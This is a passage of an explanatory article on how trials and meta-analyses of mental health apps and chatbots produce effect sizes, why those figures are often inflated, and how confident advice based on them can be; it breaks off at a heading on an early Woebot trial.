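# Weak and inflated evidence in digital mental health, and how AI should weigh it

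## How a mental health trial produces a number, and how the number can be too large

Digital mental health products are software that people use to relieve symptoms such as low mood, worry or poor sleep, or to improve general wellbeing. Self-guided apps offer exercises, mood diaries or short lessons on a phone. Internet courses give users a fixed series of lessons over several weeks, sometimes with a coach or therapist who answers questions. Chatbots deliver similar material through conversation. Much of the content comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

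A rule-based or retrieval-based chatbot, such as the CBT chatbot Woebot, selects from responses that its makers wrote in advance. A generative chatbot uses a large language model to write each reply during the conversation. It can therefore respond more closely to what the user says, but nobody checks the wording before the user sees it.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) notes that mental health chatbots are cheap, anonymous and available at any hour, while cost, distance, stigma and staff shortages keep many people away from ordinary care. General AI assistants such as ChatGPT have the same advantages, and a person who already uses one for work has nothing more to find or install. So people now ask these assistants for the help an app might give, and for advice on which app or exercise to try.

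Researchers have tested digital mental health products in hundreds of trials, and most found that users improved more than a comparison group. The published advantage is often larger than the real one. This matters for any AI assistant that gives advice on wellbeing, because its advice should be only as confident as the evidence allows.

### From a trial to an effect size

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns people by chance to an intervention or a comparison group. The comparison is necessary because people tend to join a trial when they feel worse than usual, and many would feel better a month later without any help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Researchers who only measured people before and after the intervention would attribute the whole improvement to it. In an RCT, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the same improvement happens in both,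 and researchers can attribute any remaining difference to the intervention or to luck.

Comparison groups receive different things in different trials. A waiting-list control group gets nothing during the trial but is promised the product later. In some trials the comparison group reads a leaflet or a website with general information. An active control group is given something else to use, such as a workbook, a general chatbot or a sham app, which looks like a treatment but lacks the part that is supposed to work. A trial with a waiting list can show that a product is better than waiting, but only a good active control can show that the product's particular content helps beyond the attention and hope that any plausible programme brings.

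The choice of comparison group changes the result even when the app performs the same. Suppose an app's users finish a trial with an average depression score of 9, where lower is better. If a waiting-list group finishes at 10.5, the app has an advantage of 1.5 points. If a group with a sham app finishes at 10, the advantage is 1 point.

These scores nearly always come from questionnaires that participants fill in about themselves. The most common one for depression is the PHQ-9, which Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested on 6,000 patients in American clinics. It has nine questions about symptoms over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27, and scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Mental health professionals who did not know the scores interviewed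 580 of the patients. A score of 10 or more identified 88% of those they diagnosed with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest. This is a good result for such a short form, but it comes from patients who had no product to judge. Participants in a trial usually know whether they got the app, which can bias their answers.

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert the difference between groups into a common unit. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the form that Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends for two separate groups, the calculation is:

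g = (difference between averages ÷ pooled standard deviation) × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

Here N is the total number of participants. The last bracket is the small-sample correction, which removes a slight mathematical bias in the formula. With 40 participants, it lowers the result by only 2%. It does not correct for the other reasons why small trials produce large effects.

An effect of g = 0.3 is typical for this field. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, this is a difference of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points out of 27. The severity bands are 5 points wide, so the average user has moved less than a third of the way across one band relative to the control group. The effect can also be expressed as the probability that a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen control. That probability is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below 0.3 / √2 ≈ 0.21,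 which is about 58%, compared with 50% for a product that has no effect.

The conversion into points depends on who takes part. In two British depression trials analysed in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021), the standard deviation at the start was 5.7 to 5.8, so g = 0.3 would be about 1.7 points. Among the patients without a depressive disorder in the study by Kroenke and colleagues, the standard deviation was 3.8, so g = 0.3 would be about 1.1 points.

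It is harder to say whether anyone would notice a difference of 1.5 points. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues looked for the smallest improvement on the PHQ-9 at which a patient had an even chance of reporting that she felt better. It averaged 3.7 points and rose steeply with severity, from zero for people with very mild symptoms to 14 points for the most severely depressed. Their figure is for change within one person, while 1.5 points is a difference between two group averages, which could come from small changes in everyone or large changes in a minority. The comparison therefore suggests a modest benefit, but some patients may still have felt it.

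Lakens warns against relying on the usual labels for effect sizes, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels are arbitrary, and an effect of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it were a reliable reduction in suicides.

### From many trials to one average

A single trial gives an uncertain estimate. Its 95% confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with its result. For a trial with 25 people in each group and an observed g of 0.3, the interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.86, or from slight harm to a large benefit. With 250 people in each group, it runs from 0.12 to 0.48.

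Meta-analysis statistically pools the results of several studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe most methods as variations on a weighted average in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. In the simplest version, a trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate. The trial with 250 people per group would then count ten times as much as the trial with 25.

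This simple version suits trials that all estimate the same true effect, which is rarely plausible for mental health products because apps and their users differ. Analysts mostly use a random-effects model instead, in which the true effect varies from trial to trial around an average. The estimated standard deviation of those true effects is called tau. The model adds the square of tau to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights, which makes the weights more equal. If tau is 0.25, the trial with 250 people per group counts only about twice as much as the one with 25. Deeks and colleagues point out that if small trials report systematically larger effects, a random-effects model pulls the average further towards those effects.

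Heterogeneity is variation in results between studies beyond what chance would produce. Most meta-analysts report it as I², the percentage of the observed variation that reflects real differences rather than sampling error. According to Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, authors often misread I² as a measure of how much the effects vary. An I² of 90% can occur when all the effects are large and helpful, or when they range from helpful to harmful.

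The prediction interval answers the question that I² leaves open. It is the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. The confidence interval around a pooled estimate, by contrast, shows only how precisely the analysts have located the average. Deeks and colleagues give the formula for a simple 95% prediction interval:

average ± t × √(tau² + standard error²)

The multiplier t is close to 2 when there are many trials. An invented meta-analysis of 40 trials has an average g of 0.30, a standard error of 0.05 and a tau of 0.25. Its confidence interval is 0.20 to 0.40, and its prediction interval is −0.22 to 0.82. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5, the average benefit lies between 1 and 2 points, but the next product of the same kind could leave its users anywhere from 1 point worse off to 4 points better off than the controls. More trials would keep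 narrowing the confidence interval but would hardly change the prediction interval, because the products' true effects differ.

A person who asks about one particular app needs the wider range. But this range assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, and it can mislead when there are few trials. Deeks and colleagues encourage using it with about five or more studies if the results of small trials don't clearly differ from those of large ones, whereas Brini and Leung prefer ten or more.

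### How the number becomes too large

These intervals account for chance but not for bias, which Cochrane defines as systematic error, meaning that the results would still be wrong on average if researchers repeated the same study many times. Six features of digital mental health trials can bias the estimated effect upwards.

- Weak comparison: people on a waiting list miss the attention and hope that come with any programme, so the difference between groups includes these as well as the product's own effect.
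- Unblinded self-report: participants who know that they received the product, and expect it to help, may rate their symptoms more favourably.
- Small samples: with 25 people per group an estimate must reach about 0.57 to count as statistically significant, so a true effect of 0.3 can attract notice only when luck has nearly doubled it.
- Selective publication: favourable results are more likely to reach a journal, and the average of the published trials is then higher than the average of all trials.
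- Dropout: if the people whom a product did not help stop answering questionnaires, those who remain look better than the group that started.
- Flexible analysis: researchers who try several outcomes, time points or subgroups can report whichever looks best, unless they fixed their hypotheses and analysis publicly before seeing the data, a practice called preregistration.

Reviewers assess part of this list trial by trial when they rate risk of bias, a structured judgement of how far a study's design could have distorted its result. The current Cochrane tool for randomised trials, which Sohn and colleagues used for chatbot trials, covers randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome and selection of the reported result. Reviewers rate each area as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and then rate the trial as a whole.

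Analysts can't learn what unpublished trials found by inspecting published ones, so they look for a small-study effect, a pattern in which smaller studies report larger effects. They plot each trial's effect against its precision and check whether the plot is lopsided. Publication bias can cause this pattern, but Brini and Leung stress that small trials may also report larger effects because they are less rigorous, recruit people who respond more strongly, or deliver the treatment with more care.

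Pooling trials does not cancel biases that all point the same way. A random-effects average is right only if overestimates and underestimates balance, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Pooling a hundred trials with the same flaw gives a very precise but wrong estimate. As one check, Brini and Leung recommend leaving out the trials at high risk of bias and seeing whether the effect remains.

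### How sure one can be of the estimate

Certainty of evidence is how sure one can be that an estimated effect is close to the truth. The most widely used way to rate it is GRADE, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain for Cochrane's reviewers in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. For each of GRADE's four levels, the table gives the definition from *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review of treatments for jaw disorders, and the wording that *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* lists for an important effect.

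| Certainty | Where the true effect lies | Matching wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close to the estimate | "reduces symptoms" |
| Moderate | Probably close, possibly quite different | "probably reduces symptoms" |
| Low | Perhaps quite different | "may reduce symptoms" |
| Very low | Probably quite different | "uncertain whether it reduces symptoms" |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Under the rules in Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), reviewers take off one level for a serious concern and two for a very serious one, and smaller concerns in several areas can add up to a level. There are five grounds for doing so:

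- risk of bias in the trials;
- inconsistency, meaning heterogeneity that nobody can explain;
- indirectness, where the trials studied different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question;
- imprecision, where the confidence interval is too wide to settle the matter;
- publication bias.

The rating applies to one outcome, not to a whole product. Schünemann and colleagues illustrate this with compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in the leg is rated high. For swelling, the trials found a reduction of 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, with a confidence interval of only 4.5 to 4.9, but the certainty is low because the measure of swelling had not been validated and the measurement was not blind to who wore the stockings. An effect can therefore be large and precisely estimated and still deserve little confidence. Trials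 of mental health apps do better on validation because the PHQ-9 is a tested scale, but they have the same blinding problem whenever participants know their group and rate themselves.

A low rating is not a finding that a treatment fails. It means that the trials cannot settle how well the treatment works.

### Calibration, and the difference between support and popularity

GRADE rates evidence, whereas calibration describes the source that reports it. A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gives a 70% chance. Words that express confidence can be tested in much the same way. If an assistant says that 100 practices "probably" help, and better trials later support only 40 of them, it was overconfident. A source can be well calibrated without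 knowing much. If it gives every claim a 50% chance of being true and half of them are, it is well calibrated, but its advice is of little use.

Calibrated advice on wellbeing requires separating whether a claim is true, how well it is supported and how popular it is. Suppose a thousand websites recommend a breathing exercise for anxiety, all relying on one trial that had 40 participants and compared the exercise with a waiting list. Whether the exercise reduces anxiety doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. Because the only support is a small trial with a weak comparison, an honest adviser can say little more than that it "may help". The thousand websites add no support unless some of them report evidence of their own. But a language model learns from text in which the recommendation appears a thousand times and the trial perhaps once. If the model's confidence followed the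 number of repetitions, it would recommend the exercise as firmly as a treatment supported by dozens of sound trials.

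## The meta-analysis of 176 trials of smartphone apps

*Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) pooled 176 randomised trials, more than 100 of them new since the last comprehensive meta-analysis in 2019, and found small average benefits for depression and anxiety. The apps may provide a modest benefit that costs little to deliver, or the effect may come partly from weak comparisons and from people's hope that any app will help.

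### Which trials the team pooled

The team registered its protocol in advance and last searched for trials in June 2023. Simply Psychology's *Efficacy of Mental Health Smartphone Apps for Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, a summary of the paper, lists its sources as Medline, PsycINFO, Web of Science and a database of dissertations. The meta-analysis could include unpublished trials, which gives some protection against publication bias.

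The meta-analysis included trials that compared a stand-alone mental health app with a control group or another treatment. It excluded programmes that combined an app with a website, services that only sent text messages, and apps that patients used alongside face-to-face therapy. It also excluded trials that measured depression or anxiety with a single unvalidated question.

In 43% of the trials, researchers accepted volunteers regardless of their symptoms. In another 26% they required a score above a symptom cut-off, and in only 6% they required a diagnosis. Most trials were short. Researchers followed participants for one to four weeks in 56% of them and for five to twelve weeks in 40%. Nearly half of the apps used CBT, and about a fifth taught mindfulness.

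In 60% of the trials, the control group was inactive, meaning its members joined a waiting list or only filled in the questionnaires. 23% of the trials used a placebo app as the comparison, and 11% used usual care. The pooled average therefore mostly describes how an app compares with no treatment.

### The size of the effect

For depression, the team compared 16,569 people who received an app with 17,007 controls and found an effect of g = 0.28. The Mental Elf's *Apps for depression and anxiety*, another summary, gives the 95% confidence interval as 0.23 to 0.33. For generalised anxiety, the effect among 22,394 participants was 0.26, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.31. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the depression effect is 1.4 points on the 27-point scale.

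Linardon and colleagues also report a number needed to treat of 11.5 for depression and 12.4 for anxiety. This is how many people would have to use an app for one more to benefit than would have without it. Both figures match what you get if 20% of the control group improves enough to count as a success. For depression, an effect of 0.28 then raises the share to about 28.7% among app users, a difference of 0.087, and 1 ÷ 0.087 is 11.5.

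*Standalone smartphone apps for mental health* (Weisel, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2019) found an effect on depression of 0.33 and a number needed to treat of 5.4. Most of the gap between 5.4 and the 11.5 in the 176-trial meta-analysis comes from the formula, so it doesn't show that apps became half as effective in five years. Weisel and colleagues took the chance that a random app user does better than a random control, subtracted the chance of the reverse, and divided 1 by the result. For the 176-trial meta-analysis's effect of 0.28, those chances are roughly 58% and 42%, which gives a number needed to treat of 6.4.

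### The case for a small benefit at low cost

Linardon and colleagues describe the effects on both depression and anxiety as robust after they removed small trials and trials at higher risk of bias, which a sceptic would expect to have inflated the average. The effects were also similar at different lengths of follow-up, although few trials lasted longer than three months.

Linardon, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found almost the same effect size in a newer meta-analysis, *Transdiagnostic-focused apps for depression and anxiety*, which pooled 19 trials with 5,165 participants. Transdiagnostic apps work on processes that several disorders share, instead of treating one disorder. Their effect on depression, anxiety and distress combined was 0.29 (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.40), and it was still 0.25 at follow-up. The two meta-analyses are not fully independent, because they share three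 authors and probably some trials.

The average may also understate what an app does for people who need help, because many of the 176 trials recruited people with few symptoms, who had little room to improve. According to The Mental Elf, the effect was 0.38 for apps that primarily targeted depression. *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression*, which pooled 17 studies of 2,821 people with mild to severe depression, reports 0.46, and 0.45 after leaving out the weaker of the older studies. But results varied widely between the 17 studies.

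Once an app exists, giving it to one more person costs very little. Based on the meta-analysis's number needed to treat, if a million people like those in the trials used an app as the participants did, about 87,000 of them would improve who otherwise would not have. Health services short of therapists have few other ways to reach so many people, and for people who would otherwise get no help, the relevant comparison is with no help.

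In eight direct comparisons with established treatments for depression, five of them with face-to-face treatment, apps did slightly worse (g = −0.08), and the difference was not statistically significant. Eight comparisons are too few to show that an app is as good as therapy, but they don't suggest a large gap.

### The case for a digital placebo

In *The digital placebo effect* (2016), Torous and Firth, who also co-authored the 2024 meta-analysis, gave that name to placebo-like benefits from health apps and similar technology. A person who downloads an app has decided to do something about a problem, expects some relief and gets a daily routine, and all of this could help even if the app's exercises do nothing. They argued that researchers had overlooked this possibility while apps multiplied with little evidence behind them.

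Supporting evidence came soon afterwards from a meta-analysis by Torous and his colleagues of 18 trials with 3,400 participants, reported in Psychiatric News (2017). Apps had a larger effect on depressive symptoms when the control group was on a waiting list than when it was given something like an app unrelated to mental health.

The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern in a much larger set of trials. Apps showed larger effects on depression when compared with inactive controls than with placebo apps or usual care. The Mental Elf's summary reports the same pattern for anxiety, but Simply Psychology's reports it only for trials in which anxiety was the main target.

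Two other meta-analyses show how much smaller the effect can be. Weisel and colleagues split their depression results by type of control. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (Bell, Linardon and colleagues, 2026) pooled 96 trials of self-guided apps for any mental health condition and separated publicly available apps from the rest.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | g against passive controls | g against other controls |
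|---|---|---|---|
| Weisel and colleagues | Depression | 0.41 (waiting list only) | 0.17 |
| Bell and colleagues, publicly available apps | Main symptom of each trial | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Bell and colleagues, all other apps | Main symptom of each trial | 0.51 | 0.38 |

On average, the apps that people can download did no better than the active controls (effect size 0.01). This estimate is based on only 15 comparisons, and its confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.24, so a small benefit remains possible.

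The controls in those 15 comparisons were also not all placebos. Bell and colleagues counted other digital programmes, educational material and usual treatment as active controls, and an app that only matches a useful treatment is still useful. In one trial of 4,052 people, they calculate that users of the sleep app Good Sleep 365 did worse than the comparison group by 0.54. Such a result lowers the average but doesn't measure a placebo effect. The apps that the public can't obtain still had an advantage of 0.38 over active controls, so it would be wrong to conclude that an app's content never matters.

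Sham apps would be the best way to measure a digital placebo, but nobody knows how well they work as placebos. *Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* reviewed 313 studies of digital treatments and found shams in 68 of them. No team had validated its sham as a placebo. Most shams replaced the active component with something neutral, such as neutral pictures instead of positive ones, but seven used a different active component. A trial underestimates the real app's effect if the sham itself helps people, and overestimates it if participants can tell that they have the sham.

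### What the sensitivity analyses leave in place

The effect on depression remained when the team removed weaker trials, but it was smaller in trials with better controls. Both can be true because a large, carefully run trial can still compare the app with a waiting list. Removing small trials doesn't correct for that weak comparison, or for participants knowing they received the app when they rate their own symptoms.

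Removing trials at high risk of bias also helps less than it seems to, because most of the remaining trials still have problems. The Mental Elf reports that only 6% of the 176 trials met all five of the team's quality criteria, 21% met four and 32% met three. Bell and colleagues rated 10% of their trials as low risk, 76% as raising some concerns and 15% as high risk. When they dropped the high-risk trials, the effect of publicly available apps fell from 0.33 to 0.32. The worst trials therefore had little effect on the estimate, but the large middle group had the same common weaknesses, mainly unblinded self-report and analyses that were not preregistered.

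Reviewers disagree on what counts as a flaw. Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, examined 169 trials with 41,807 participants. They judged 97% of the trials to be at low risk of bias from unblinded outcome assessment, although only 30% were at low risk for the blinding of participants and staff. Bell and colleagues named outcome measurement as one of the most frequent problems, especially when participants who knew their group rated themselves. The two teams probably treated questionnaires differently. If a risk-of-bias filter accepts self-report from unblinded participants, it cannot be used to test whether self-report inflates the effect.

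Bell and colleagues adjusted for publication bias using trim-and-fill, which adds estimates for trials that seem to be missing from a lopsided funnel plot and recalculates the average. The adjustment halved the effect for publicly available apps, from 0.33 to 0.17, but raised it for the other apps, from 0.45 to 0.65. Journals have no obvious reason to suppress disappointing results for one set of apps and good results for the other. The adjustments may instead reflect real differences between small and large trials, so 0.17 is better treated as a warning that 0.33 may be too high than as a corrected estimate.

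More trials of the same kind would not resolve this. In *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025) found minimal evidence that the quality of app trials has improved over the years.

How much the digital placebo matters depends on the decision. A person who would otherwise do nothing benefits from hope and routine as well as from the exercises, so the figure of 0.28 is a fair starting point for her, though unblinded self-report probably makes it too high. A person choosing between a paid app and a free workbook needs the comparison with active controls, where the app's advantage is smaller and may be zero.

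Weisel and colleagues were much more critical of apps than the 2024 team, although they found a slightly larger effect. They pooled 19 trials, which included 3,681 adults with raised symptoms, and concluded that stand-alone apps "cannot be recommended based on the current level of evidence". Their confidence interval for depression ran from 0.10 to 0.57, and only one of the trials had a low overall risk of bias. They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, self-injury or drinking, and they worried that an ineffective app might keep people away from treatment that works.

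The later trials narrowed the interval to about a fifth of that width, so we can now be confident that app users report slightly better scores than controls on average. But the objections about what the controls received and how researchers measured the outcome are as strong as they were in 2019.

### From the average app to a particular one

A pooled effect describes a collection of products, and the effect of any one app may differ from it. Bell and colleagues give a prediction interval of −0.60 to 1.27 for publicly available apps. Using the same standard deviation as before, this means the next app of this kind could leave its users anywhere from 3 PHQ-9 points worse off than controls to 6 points better off.

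Some of this variation depends on the condition an app treats. Linardon and colleagues found effects of 0.52 for social anxiety, 0.51 for obsessive-compulsive symptoms and 0.12 for post-traumatic stress. The effects were 0.90 for fear of heights and −0.12 for panic, but each of those rests on two trials. The team urged caution about all five results because most of the trials were small and at high risk of bias. Effects on depression were larger for apps that used CBT or included a chatbot.

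Individual apps differ even more. Bell and colleagues list an effect of 0.97 for ZeroPhobia, which treats fear of heights, in a trial with 193 people. They list 0.05 for the meditation app Calm in a sleep trial with 263 people, and 0.14 for its competitor Headspace in an anxiety trial with 163. All three trials used passive controls, so a weak comparison can't explain why the two well-known apps did so much worse.

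The same app can also produce different results in different trials. PTSD Coach, a free app for people with post-traumatic stress, had effects of 0.52, 0.35 and −0.04 in three trials. For the trial with the effect of 0.35, which had 120 participants, Weisel and colleagues had calculated 0.14. How analysts extract data can therefore change the effect calculated from a single trial.

Kraiss and colleagues tried to predict whether an app works from its contents. They coded which of 34 techniques each app offered, from relaxation to exposure exercises, and related each technique to improvement. Most were associated with improvement in depression, typically by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. But the analysis also included the control groups, which offered 0.7 techniques on average, compared with 6.8 in the app groups. Relaxation appeared in 99 of the 173 app groups and only 5 of the 167 control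 groups, so much of its apparent benefit could be the difference between having an app and not having one. Familiar CBT techniques are a reason to consider an app, but a trial is still needed to show that it works.

Few apps on sale have been tested in a controlled trial. Bell and colleagues searched for controlled trials published up to July 2024 and found 81 distinct self-guided apps. In the summer of 2025, they found 42 of these in app stores or on public websites and confirmed that 18 were unavailable. They could not trace the other 21, whose researchers did not reply. Only 17 of the 42 were free to use without an access code.

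App stores offer an estimated 10,000 mental health apps, so the 42 apps the review counted make up less than half a percent. The comparison is rough, because the estimate dates from 2019 and the review included only self-guided apps tested on people with a diagnosis or raised symptoms, in trials published in English-language journals. Trials since July 2024 would add a few more apps.

The apps that reach the market also don't seem to be the ones with the best evidence. Apps released to the public did not have larger effects overall, or better trials, than those that were not. Bell and colleagues suggest that commercial buyers place little value on evidence, and that academic teams often lack the money and skills to maintain a product after a study ends. They also cite a higher estimate, from 2019, that 3% of mental health apps have published evidence of their own efficacy.

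## Chatbot meta-analyses that disagree

In the meta-analysis by Linardon and colleagues, apps that included a chatbot had larger effects on depression than other apps. Other teams have pooled trials of chatbots alone, and their average effects on depression range from 0.21 to 0.82 standard deviations. On a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5 points, that is a benefit of about 1 to 4 points. Many trials appear in several of these reviews, so much of the spread comes from how each team selected, sorted and analysed them.

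### Which trials went into each average

Sohn and colleagues found an effect of 0.31 on depression and compared it with three earlier results. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2024) had reported 0.82, and He and colleagues (2023) had reported 0.29. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (Li and colleagues, 2023) had reported 0.64.

The highest figure comes from Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues, who reviewed a broader group than chatbots: self-administered programs that process language, including automated voice-response systems, virtual assistants and tools that detect the sentiment of a text. Li and colleagues accepted only AI-based conversational agents and had 15 randomised trials to pool by May 2023. He and colleagues covered conversational agents in general and pooled 32 trials with 6,089 participants, according to *A Hybrid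 AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support*. Sohn and colleagues accepted any text-based chatbot and any control group, and included 20 more trials than the earlier reviews.

Newer reviews also differ in which studies they include. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) looked at adolescents and young adults. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covered only chatbots that teach CBT to adults with symptoms. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included only studies that used the PHQ-9. Two reviews cover generative chatbots. One is *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025). The other is a paper in the Journal of Medical Internet Research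 that Yesil summarised on 30 November 2026 in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*.

In the table, a positive number means fewer depressive symptoms than in the control group. Several of the teams use the opposite sign.

| Review | What it covered | Effect on depression (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues | Self-administered language-processing programs | 0.82 |
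| Li and colleagues | AI-based agents, 15 trials | 0.64 |
| Zhang | Generative chatbots, 8 of 14 trials | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) |
| Huang and colleagues | AI-driven chatbots, 11 trials | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) |
| Feng and colleagues | Ages 15 to 39, 31 trials in the review | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Yuan and colleagues | CBT chatbots, 10 trials | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) |
| Sohn and colleagues | Any text-based chatbot, 38 trials | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) |
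| He and colleagues | Conversational agents, 32 trials in the review | 0.29 |
| Review summarised by Yesil | Generative chatbots, 20 trials in the review | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) |

Differences in who took part could explain much of this spread. In depression trials, Sohn and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 in clinical samples (10 trials), 0.34 in subclinical samples of people with some symptoms or raised risk (14 trials), and 0.07 in nonclinical samples (14 trials). A plain average across all 38 trials is 0.32, almost the same as their pooled result. Leaving out the nonclinical trials raises it to about 0.47, although no chatbot has performed better. A review that requires symptoms at the start should therefore report a larger effect than one that accepts everybody.

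However, reviewers disagree about who had symptoms. Yuan and colleagues accepted ten trials as studies of people with symptoms, but Sohn and colleagues put four of them in their nonclinical group. One of those four tested a chatbot on health workers in Malawi, and another on women who had recently given birth.

### What the 39 trials can support

Sohn and colleagues searched for trials published up to October 2025 and found 39. They pooled 38 trials with 7,401 participants for depression and 34 trials with 7,621 participants for anxiety. The pooled effect for anxiety was 0.28 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.51). Heterogeneity (I²) was 85% for depression and 94% for anxiety.

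The published figures are enough to estimate a rough prediction interval for depression. If the trials had about equal weight, the confidence interval and I² imply a tau of about 0.4. The true effect in a new trial could then range from about half a standard deviation worse than the control group to more than one standard deviation better.

The team rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, most often because participants rated their own symptoms and could tell which group they were in. The usual check is to drop the high-risk trials and see whether the effect remains, but that would leave only four trials.

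Huang and colleagues used the same Cochrane tool but rated seven of their 11 trials at low risk of bias, four as raising some concerns and none at high risk. Ten of those trials also appear in the review by Sohn and colleagues, who rated all but four of their trials at high risk. Sohn and colleagues must therefore have rated at least six of the ten shared trials at high risk. One trial compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline for parents in Hong Kong. Zhang rated it at high risk, and Huang and colleagues rated it at low risk.

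The larger effect in clinical samples is the most encouraging result for people who need help, but only two of the ten clinical trials recruited people for depression. These were the trial of the generative chatbot Therabot and a trial with 17 adolescents. The others enrolled people with insomnia, type 2 diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome, arthritis or diabetes, Parkinson's disease, panic disorder, or chronic pain, or people awaiting treatment for an eating disorder. The average effect of 0.64 across these groups is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would work for someone with depression.

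Sohn and colleagues caution that regression to the mean may account for part of the larger improvement in clinical samples. In a randomised trial, however, it should affect both groups equally unless more people drop out of one than the other. Their point that people with few symptoms have little room to improve is more convincing. They also note that the subgroup analyses compare different trials, which may differ in much besides their participants.

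The type of control group made no significant difference in their analysis, unlike in the meta-analyses of apps, but this may only be because few trials used a demanding control. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of university students, reports results separately by type of control. Three comparisons with inactive or low-intensity controls gave an effect of 0.41 on depression. Two comparisons of the problem-solving chatbot MYLO with another conversational program showed no reliable benefit. Their interval ran from 0.58 in MYLO's favour to 0.91 against it, which is too wide to show which program worked better.

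There is little evidence that the benefit lasts. A study by He and colleagues found that short-term effects did not consistently persist at longer follow-up. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) also cites a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

Most of the trials also can't show whether chatbots are safe, because researchers reported neither systematic safety monitoring nor data on adverse events in 23 of the 39.

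### Generative chatbots

There are fewer trials of generative chatbots, and they are more recent. Sohn and colleagues included eight, half of them published in 2025. The pooled effect of the eight was not statistically significant, and it did not differ significantly from that of retrieval-based chatbots. With so few trials, the analysis could have missed a real difference in either direction.

Zhang pooled 14 trials and found an effect of 0.30, with a confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.59. This average combines effects on anxiety, depression, stress, low mood and loneliness, while the 0.49 in the table is for depression alone. Some of the trials had little to do with mental health care. In one, patients used ChatGPT while deciding whether to consent to knee surgery, and in others, students practised spoken English with a chatbot and researchers measured their anxiety.

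Zhang's prediction interval runs from −0.85 to 1.67, so the next generative chatbot could help its users a great deal or leave them clearly worse off than the controls. The limits look wrong, because a prediction interval should be centred on the average and this one is centred on 0.41 instead. Deeks and colleagues' formula gives roughly −1.0 to 1.6 from Zhang's other figures, which is about as wide. Zhang rated none of the 14 trials at low risk of bias.

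In this review, chatbots built for company or emotional support had a much larger effect (0.77) than chatbots built for a task (0.01). This difference doesn't show that companionship treats depression, because the two groups also differed in their users, their purpose and the symptoms that researchers measured. The task group included chatbots that explained anaesthesia or taught English.

The paper that Yesil summarises is newer and larger, and its result is weaker. It pooled 20 trials and found effects of 0.21 on depression and 0.14 on anxiety, but the anxiety effect was not statistically significant. It rated 14 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Under a more cautious calculation, the interval for depression ran from −0.04 to 0.46, which includes zero. The paper rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low, which in GRADE's wording means that generative chatbots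 "may" reduce symptoms, or that it is uncertain whether they do.

Yesil goes further and suggests that simpler rule-based products achieve equivalent results, but the pooled figures do not establish that. To find out whether generated replies add anything, a trial would need to compare the two kinds of chatbot directly.

Li and colleagues reported larger effects for generative chatbots than for retrieval-based ones, but Feng and colleagues later found consistent effects for retrieval-based chatbots and inconclusive ones for generative chatbots. Part of the conflict may come from labelling. Sohn and colleagues class the Chinese chatbot XiaoE as retrieval-based and another, XiaoNan, as generative, while Yuan and colleagues do the reverse. The Sohn and Zhang reviews both class Elomia, a Ukrainian chatbot from 2021, as generative, but the Zhang review lists its underlying model as RoBERTa, which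 was designed to analyse text rather than write it. Results from these older systems are weak evidence of what a current language model can do.

### An early Woebot trial, and an effect of 3.30

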